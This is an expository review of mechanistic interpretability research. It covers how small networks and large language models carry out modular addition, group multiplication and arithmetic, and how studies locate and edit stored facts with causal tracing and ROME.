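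To test this, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embeddings. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain values of a − b, while an ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial data generated from the other. A score of 75% is therefore no evidence for either formula, though someone who had tried only the Clock might have taken it for a fairly good fit.

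### Addition through remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They analyzed single neurons, clusters of neurons with the same frequency, and whole networks, and compared what they found to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. To add 45 and 56 modulo 91, one can add their remainders separately:

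| | 45 | 56 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remainder after dividing by 13 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is in both lists, so the answer is 10.

Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π · 11a/66) has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. But 67 is prime, so it has no useful cosets. With modulus 67, the same wave is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it keeps falling with each step. McCracken and colleagues call a set of this kind an approximate coset:

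{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

Here d is the step that shifts the wave by the smallest possible amount, which in this example is a step of 6 in either direction.

In the proposed algorithm, the network uses several frequencies. For each one, its neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network then adds up the neurons' outputs. A wrong answer may be close to the right one at one frequency, but it is rarely close at all of them. The Clock and the Pizza would then differ only in how they carry out these steps.

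### Could the abstract account fail?

An account might cover every network only because it predicts very little. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the number of steps, so the set can be very large. For example, the wave with frequency 11 and modulus 67 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons fire only on approximate cosets if their inputs follow such waves, so once we know the inputs do, finding approximate cosets adds no evidence.

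McCracken and colleagues also tested predictions that could have failed. They prove that a network needs few frequencies, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies for modulus 59, or nine for modulus 5,900, are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least a tenth of its own size. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks still got every answer right in most settings. With modulus 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the remainder method.

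The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but a network can learn more. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about half as many frequencies as the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces the number, so that it grows logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The abstract account also omits whether the network's confidence drops when a and b are far apart on the circle, which is what distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. The logits in the theorem have no factor that depends on a − b. Two networks can both fit the account and still be weak on different inputs.

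Some of the same researchers later examined the details in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They trained 703 networks of each of four types and also studied the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both released networks, the inputs to the first-layer neurons of one frequency formed the flat disc that averaging produces, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of their variance. The researchers conclude that both types of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

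That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The researchers used a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical to compare ordinary and fixed attention. It was about 0.03 for the inputs on which neurons fire most, but 0.78 for Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the two inputs affect the logits in the same way. They also report that a few neurons in the ordinary transformers respond to a + b directly, as the Clock requires. These transformers may therefore rely mostly on the Pizza and slightly on the Clock.

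A more detailed account can also make more specific predictions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the combined output of the neurons in a simple network without attention, assuming squared activations and neurons spread evenly over all frequencies and phases. The logits have their highest peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 10 and 18. The logits in McCracken and colleagues' theorem have no such false peaks, so only the detailed account predicts which wrong answers the network comes closest to giving.

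### Permutations: representations or cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. For example, swapping the first and third cards in the row 1 2 3 4 and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. The 120 permutations of five cards form a group called S₅. In a group, combining any two members gives another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Numbers under modular addition also form a group.

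Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations, x and y. They proposed a generalization of the Clock based on representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and computes

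logit for z = tr ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)

Here z⁻¹ is the inverse of z, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When z is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. One of their main findings was that each neuron's weights are built from the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that move the fifth card to first place". Suppose the first permutation moves the fifth card to place j, and the second moves the card in place k to first place. Together they move the fifth card to first place only if j = k. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

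| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first permutation, by j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second permutation, by k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel only if j = k. If their sum is positive, the neuron fires, which counts against every permutation in the coset. If the sum is negative, a partner neuron with the signs reversed can fire instead. There are 25 such tests for five cards, and their results identify the permutation.

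In 126 of 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one permutation's input to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the inputs have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a representation whose matrices are single numbers. They argued that the logits resemble traces only because two permutations with a large trace also tend to share many cosets.

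### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had described how the neurons work together. Both had missed what the paper calls a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For four cards, the corners of a tetrahedron form such a set, because each permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners in the same way. For five cards, the simplest case is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

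A neuron's weights then take the form

- for the first input, b · ρ(x)a
- for the second input, −a · ρ(y)b′
- for the output, −b · ρ(z)b′

where b and b′ are vectors from the ρ-set. The network has a neuron for every pair of these vectors, and all the neurons share the same vector a.

Both earlier findings follow from this. The weights come from a single representation because they are built from ρ. They follow cosets because all permutations that move b′ to the same corner give the same second-input weight, and the first input works similarly. Conversely, any input weights with both properties must take this form.

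Adding up the neurons gives

score for z = −Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

For the right z, the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place. We can check with the tetrahedron that this gives the highest score. The dot product of a corner with itself is 1, and with any other corner −1/3. A pair with b = b′ contributes nothing, because its ReLU value is zero. For the right answer, every other pair contributes a third of its ReLU value. For a wrong answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves some corner b′ to a different corner b, and that pair subtracts its whole ReLU value instead.

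Suppose a · b is 3, 1, −1 and −3 for the four corners. The ReLU values add up to 20, so the right answer scores 6.7. An answer off by a swap of the first two corners scores 4, and one off by a swap of the first and last scores −1.3.

The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the first representation and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

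### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also measured how much each account explains, using a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the margin by which the right answer beats the others in the idealized network.
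3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A bad explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful proof must also be faster than that. The ρ-set account saves time because its idealized network has the same margin for every pair, so the second step takes only one run.

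Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. These failures showed where the researchers' explanation was incomplete. Many of the networks for which the proof failed departed from the explanation, either because *a* varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. In the 55 networks without these problems, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

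The coset account yielded a guarantee of only 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it sounds, because the account leaves many of the weights unspecified and the proof has to use the worst case for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't explain how ReLU multiplies matrices.

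The experiments that had supported the coset account are weaker evidence than they had seemed, because Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the account cannot describe. The absolute-value test has a similar weakness. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in a network trained on modular addition, and its accuracy stayed at 100%. They explain this without cosets. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across the neurons. When they replaced ReLU with x alone, accuracy fell to 4%, about the level of guessing.

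A proof of this kind checks an explanation against the network's weights, which is a stricter test than a set of interventions. But it needs an explanation precise enough to build a network from, and so far such explanations have required a very small network and a task with a complete mathematical description.

### More abstraction or more detail

McCracken and colleagues reconciled the Clock and the Pizza with a more abstract description that omits the differences between them. This helps show what networks of different designs have in common, but not which inputs a particular network is likely to get wrong. Wu and colleagues reconciled the explanations based on representations and cosets by identifying what both had left out. Their account gives researchers more to check, such as the number of neurons a circuit needs, but it fits only about half of the networks they trained.

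McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, but they tested only the groups of modular addition. They base the conjecture partly on the claim that Stander and colleagues had refuted the representation account. Wu and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because the two properties occur together in S₅ networks. The conjecture would be easier to test if McCracken and colleagues specified how large an approximate coset can be.

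Papers from 2026 still describe these networks in different ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all known algorithms for modular addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November, treats the Clock and the Pizza as distinct, and uses a measure from Zhong and colleagues to tell which of the two its networks resemble. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks trained on groups in terms of representations, and notes that different random seeds lead to different representations.

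Recent theory also supports the explanation based on representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proved that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn a group's irreducible representations one at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The resulting weights have the same general form as b · ρ(x)a. The proof uses squared activations and an approximate loss, and it doesn't require b to belong to a ρ-set, so it doesn't explain why neurons follow cosets. Training networks on S₅ with squared activations and looking for cosets would show whether the coset structure depends on ReLU.

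## Addition in language models

Large language models usually get a sum like 36 + 59 right in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. Researchers have explained this ability in terms of attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, directions, and learned features.

### Heads and MLP blocks

Explanations of addition largely agree at the coarsest level. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, intervened on four models and found that information about the numbers moves to the last token, where late MLP blocks process it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B using activation patching. For addition, six heads and the MLP blocks gave a faithfulness of 0.97. On 36 + 59, head 16.21 would copy information about 36 to the equals sign, head 15.13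 would do the same for 59, and head 2.2 for the plus sign. A classifier can read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward, so the later MLP blocks probably produce it.

Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 0.97 is the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit. The right answer can score high on this measure without having the highest logit, so the figure doesn't mean that the circuit gets 97% of sums right. The account also leaves out how the MLP blocks get from 36 and 59 to 95. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis can't explain that step in detail.

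### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons within the blocks and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 middle and late layers. Faithfulness remained high when they replaced the activations of the other neurons in those layers with their averages, although the 200 make up only about 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. A neuron might fire when one of the numbers or the result falls within a range, leaves a certain remainder, or has a certain digit in a certain place. To classify a neuron, the researchers counted how many prompts fit a rule, say k, and took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active. If at least 60% of those fit the rule, the neuron counted as following it. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron promoted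 the right one. This method matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one rule. Some of the matches may be coincidences, because the list of possible rules is long and the researchers chose the 60% threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

For 36 + 59, the active neurons should include some for each of these rules: the first number is below 50, the result is odd, the result ends in 5, and the result is in the nineties. No single rule determines the answer, but 95 gets the most support overall. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts.

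Heuristics also appear in attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into units smaller than heads, and found that each unit fetched numbers according to several unrelated heuristics. An explanation such as "this head copies the first number" may therefore summarize many smaller rules.

### Numbers on a helix

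Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They modeled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted by regression. The term a places the numbers along a line, and each period T adds a circle, so the numbers wind around the line in a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models then add the angles, as in the Clock algorithm found in small networks. For 36 + 59, this gives:

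| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it exactly, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. The shorter periods help separate them.

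One test of the helix ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Principal components, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of dimensions, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no real effect.

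The activations at the last token also fit a helix for a + b. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to that token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers set about 99% of the neurons to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the other 1% with fitted periodic functions, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

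The Clock explanation is weakest at the step that combines the two numbers, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the operation that turns two helices into one. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. If a model represents numbers as helices, any method of reaching 95, including a bag of heuristics, could end with the helix for 95. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect is due to Llama's gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream.

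### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92". Another finds the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as people do on paper.

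Interventions supported the graph. Reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, and doing the same for "ends in 9" changed it to 91. The feature for the pair 6 and 9 also fires outside of written sums. For example, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

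The researchers also explained why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. Suppose a feature should fire whenever the sum is 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Before the nonlinearity, its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature fires on the first two sums, it must also fire on at least one of the others, where the answer isn't 5. The model needs an intermediate step to avoid this, although gated neurons can also avoid it by multiplying two such inputs.

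### How heuristic neurons could build a helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the heuristics as an opposing view to the evidence for algorithms. But the same neurons could fit both descriptions. Suppose θ is the angle of the sum on the circle for last digits, and four neurons respond to it:

| Neuron fires most at | Activation | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (sum ends in 0) | max(0, cos θ) | (1, 0) |
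| 90° (between 2 and 3) | max(0, sin θ) | (0, 1) |
| 180° (sum ends in 5) | max(0, −cos θ) | (−1, 0) |
| 270° (between 7 and 8) | max(0, −sin θ) | (0, −1) |

The neurons' outputs add up to (cos θ, sin θ), exactly the right point on the circle. For 36 + 59, only the neuron for 180° fires. It looks like a heuristic for sums that end in about 5 when studied alone. Ablating it ruins sums that end in 5 but doesn't affect sums that end in 0. So the finding that ablating a heuristic mostly harms the prompts that fit it doesn't favor the heuristics explanation over the helix explanation.

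In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons much like these in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which the helix had fit less well. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries the sum, then picked out 28 neurons in layer 18 that write strongly into it. The neurons form groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the remaining neurons in that layer's MLP block to zero cut it only to 86%. The activations of these 28 neurons change with the sum, unlike those of the steady neurons that Yavuz found.

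Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only those two shifted probability toward neighboring answers, so for 36 + 59 the model should become more likely to answer 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out the periods of 20 and 50, which may be another reason for their weaker fit.

The sum also seems to exist as a separate quantity that the model can use for other tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, since August is month 8. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Rules that only promote number words wouldn't explain this.

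However, the experiments don't establish that the model uses the Clock. On the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have two inputs that each respond to a different number, which would let the neurons multiply the two numbers. But on ordinary addition, both inputs of every neuron respond to both numbers. Changing the answer by moving points around the circles also took a push ten times the circles' normal size.

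### Neurons that don't fit the helix

Nikankin and colleagues give examples of neurons in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, including two that follow different patterns. Neuron 2919 most strongly promotes 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 and other numbers ending in 63 or 64, as expected of a neuron with a period of 100. Neuron 9208 most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, but not 154 or 354. A neuron could produce such a range by combining several periods with the helix's straight line, but nobody has shown that this one does. The Anthropic researchers also found features for numbers that start with certain digits, and periods don't describe these features well.

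Late features and late neurons may often be the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active features matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. The other features varied more between training runs. If the same is true of Claude, the resemblance between Anthropic's features and the heuristic neurons is less surprising and provides weaker independent confirmation. Features for pairs of digits could still be combinations of many neurons.

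The accounts are also based on different models and sums. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but under different conditions. GPT-J got 23% of sums right with numbers up to 300 and no instructions, and 80.5% with numbers up to 99 and an instruction to output only a number. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are separate releases, and only Anthropic's researchers studied Claude. Some of the differences between the accounts may therefore come from differences between the models.

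### Errors of ten

If a model added digit by digit without carrying, it would answer 85 for 36 + 59 instead of 95. A model that added angles could also answer 85 if it misread the circle with period 100, but it could just as plausibly answer 105. A model with parallel paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the last digit, could also answer 85 if its estimate were too low. The nearest number ending in 5 is 95 when the estimate is 92, but 85 when the estimate is 89.

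Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. This is evidence against missed carries as the cause of these errors, but it is consistent with the model either adding angles or using parallel paths.

The heuristics account doesn't yet predict which wrong answer a model will give. Nikankin and colleagues found that sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, but that these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less. A stronger test would be to add up how much the neurons promote each possible number and check whether the model's wrong answer has the highest total.

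### Swapping one digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between additions in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2 in the units, and copied each group's activations from one sum to another. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

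In Llama 3 8B, copying the units group changed the answer as predicted in 51% of additions, copying the tens group in 33%, and copying the hundreds group in 68.5%. The separation is far from clean. Copying the units group lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised that of the predicted answer by only 31. About 30 points went to answers that no mixture of the two sums' digits would produce. Together, the groups include about 60% of the neurons in each layer.

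Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of these groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. These findings are also compatible with the helix, since a neuron with a period of 10 responds to the last digit too.

Their experiment with carries better distinguishes the accounts. They copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the groups work independently, the answer should be 572. If the model instead keeps a rough size of 578 and looks for the nearest number ending in 2, the answer should be 582, since 582 is four away from 578 and 572 is six away. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582.

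This favors separate digits over a rough size in Llama 3 8B, at least for three-digit sums. It also suggests that something outside the units group handles carries, but Sutter and colleagues' tests of a supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B don't establish where. The separate-digit and rough-size accounts make different predictions only when the new last digit is more than five below the old one, so repeating the experiment with only those pairs would be a sharper test. Anthropic's interventions on 36 + 59 can't distinguish the two accounts in Claude, because 98 and 91 keep the tens digit of 95 and are also the nearest numbers to 95 with those last digits.

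## Factual recall and two-step questions

A model that knows the Space Needle is in Seattle must have stored that fact somewhere in its weights, because it can't work the fact out the way it can work out 36 + 59. If researchers know where the fact is stored, they should be able to change the stored fact by editing that place, and many have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place.

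### Where tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to search for facts in GPT-2 XL. They recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. They repeated the noisy run with one activation restored to its recorded value, and measured how much of the original probability of "Seattle" this recovered.

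Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same pattern in another model, GPT-J.

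Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored facts about it to the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the last token. An account of the heads that extract an answer and one of the MLP blocks that store it may therefore describe two stages of the same process. The two accounts would conflict if the heads supplied the fact themselves, because restoring MLP outputs at the subject should then have little effect.

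Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed a finer unit, the knowledge neuron. They used gradients to pick out the neurons associated with a fact in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They checked their choice by turning these neurons up or down to make the model express the fact more or less strongly.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the down-projection matrix W of one MLP block. Let k\* be the block's hidden activation at the end of the subject's name, and v\* an output that would make the model give the new answer. For any hidden activation k, the edited matrix Ŵ gives

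Ŵk = Wk + s(k) (v\* − Wk\*)

s(k) = (C⁻¹k\* · k) / (C⁻¹k\* · k\*)

The matrix C describes how the activations vary together in ordinary text. For the edited subject, s is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. For another subject with s = 0.05, the output moves by only 5% of the correction. ROME therefore changes how the block responds to one direction across all its neurons, rather than a few chosen neurons.

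"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time on reworded prompts. With an edit based on knowledge neurons, it preferred the false answer on 28.7% of the original prompts, compared with 22.2% before any edit. This is weak evidence against knowledge neurons as an explanation, because a method can correctly locate a fact and still be bad at changing it.

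ROME worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the same region that Meng and colleagues had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the model stores its facts there.

### Tracing does not predict where to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. If an edit has to reach the place where the model stores a fact, these facts should be harder to change by editing layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model.

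The tracing effect was a poor predictor of how well an edit succeeded. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that the edits left little variation for tracing to explain. In every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts, used a second model, or edited by ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it did best on an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer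 despite the same kind of noise that tracing adds.

### Why both results can be true

Tracing shows where information about the answer is during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 4. If an edit in layer 6 raises the logit of "Paris" by 10, the model will answer "Paris", even if layer 6 had nothing to do with the original fact.

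Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them do. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle MLP layers. If this conjecture is right, it explains why ROME works, but it also weakens the case for using ROME to confirm where a fact is stored. A successful edit in layer 6 shows that layer 6 can hold the new fact, but under this conjecture several other layers could have held it too.

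The two teams disagree about how surprising this is. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers barely affects its behavior. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, which makes it puzzling that a fact can enter the stream at so many points. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is where ROME works best on average.

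### What an edit changes inside the model

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) traced feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B before and after an edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They edited several MLP layers at once and used the same cross-layer transcoder for both circuits. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, where they had made the edit, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. The features that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. One of them had responded to phrases like "Louvre Museum in Paris".

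This fits the idea that an edit overrides the old answer from somewhere else, but the late "Paris" features would also disappear if the edit had erased the fact at its source. Some of the new features seem to come from the editing method. One, at the subject's last token, appeared in 12 of the 25 edits examined, although the edited facts were unrelated. The transcoder fitted the model less well on the edited fact, so the second circuit is less reliable than the first.

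In 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the same neuron adds "John" to the stream when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with one of the Gospels. A search for knowledge neurons might select this neuron for either fact, but saying that it stores one of them would be misleading.

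A model may also keep the old knowledge after its answer changes. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or in one step, by using a memorized link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their feature graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to produce "Austin", and there is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

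The researchers tested the graph on the model itself by forcing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in this way weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. They also suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is the strongest because the two-step account predicts that specific answer, not just a wrong one. It also shows that the intermediate step can outweigh the shortcut, at least under an intervention of that strength.

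Arora and colleagues tested the matching groups of neurons they found in Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except the one labeled "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

The two accounts agree well, considering that they use different units and describe different models. The matching labels are weaker evidence than the matching effects, because Arora and colleagues knew the feature categories and hand-picked neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. Multiplying the "Texas" neurons' own activations also can't show whether those neurons would carry "California" equally well. To test that, one could copy their activations from the Oakland question and see whether Llama answers "Sacramento".

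Neither study shows that only its groups could change the answer. Both teams used interventions stronger than simple removal, which makes it more likely that other groups could change it too.

### The Lion King neurons

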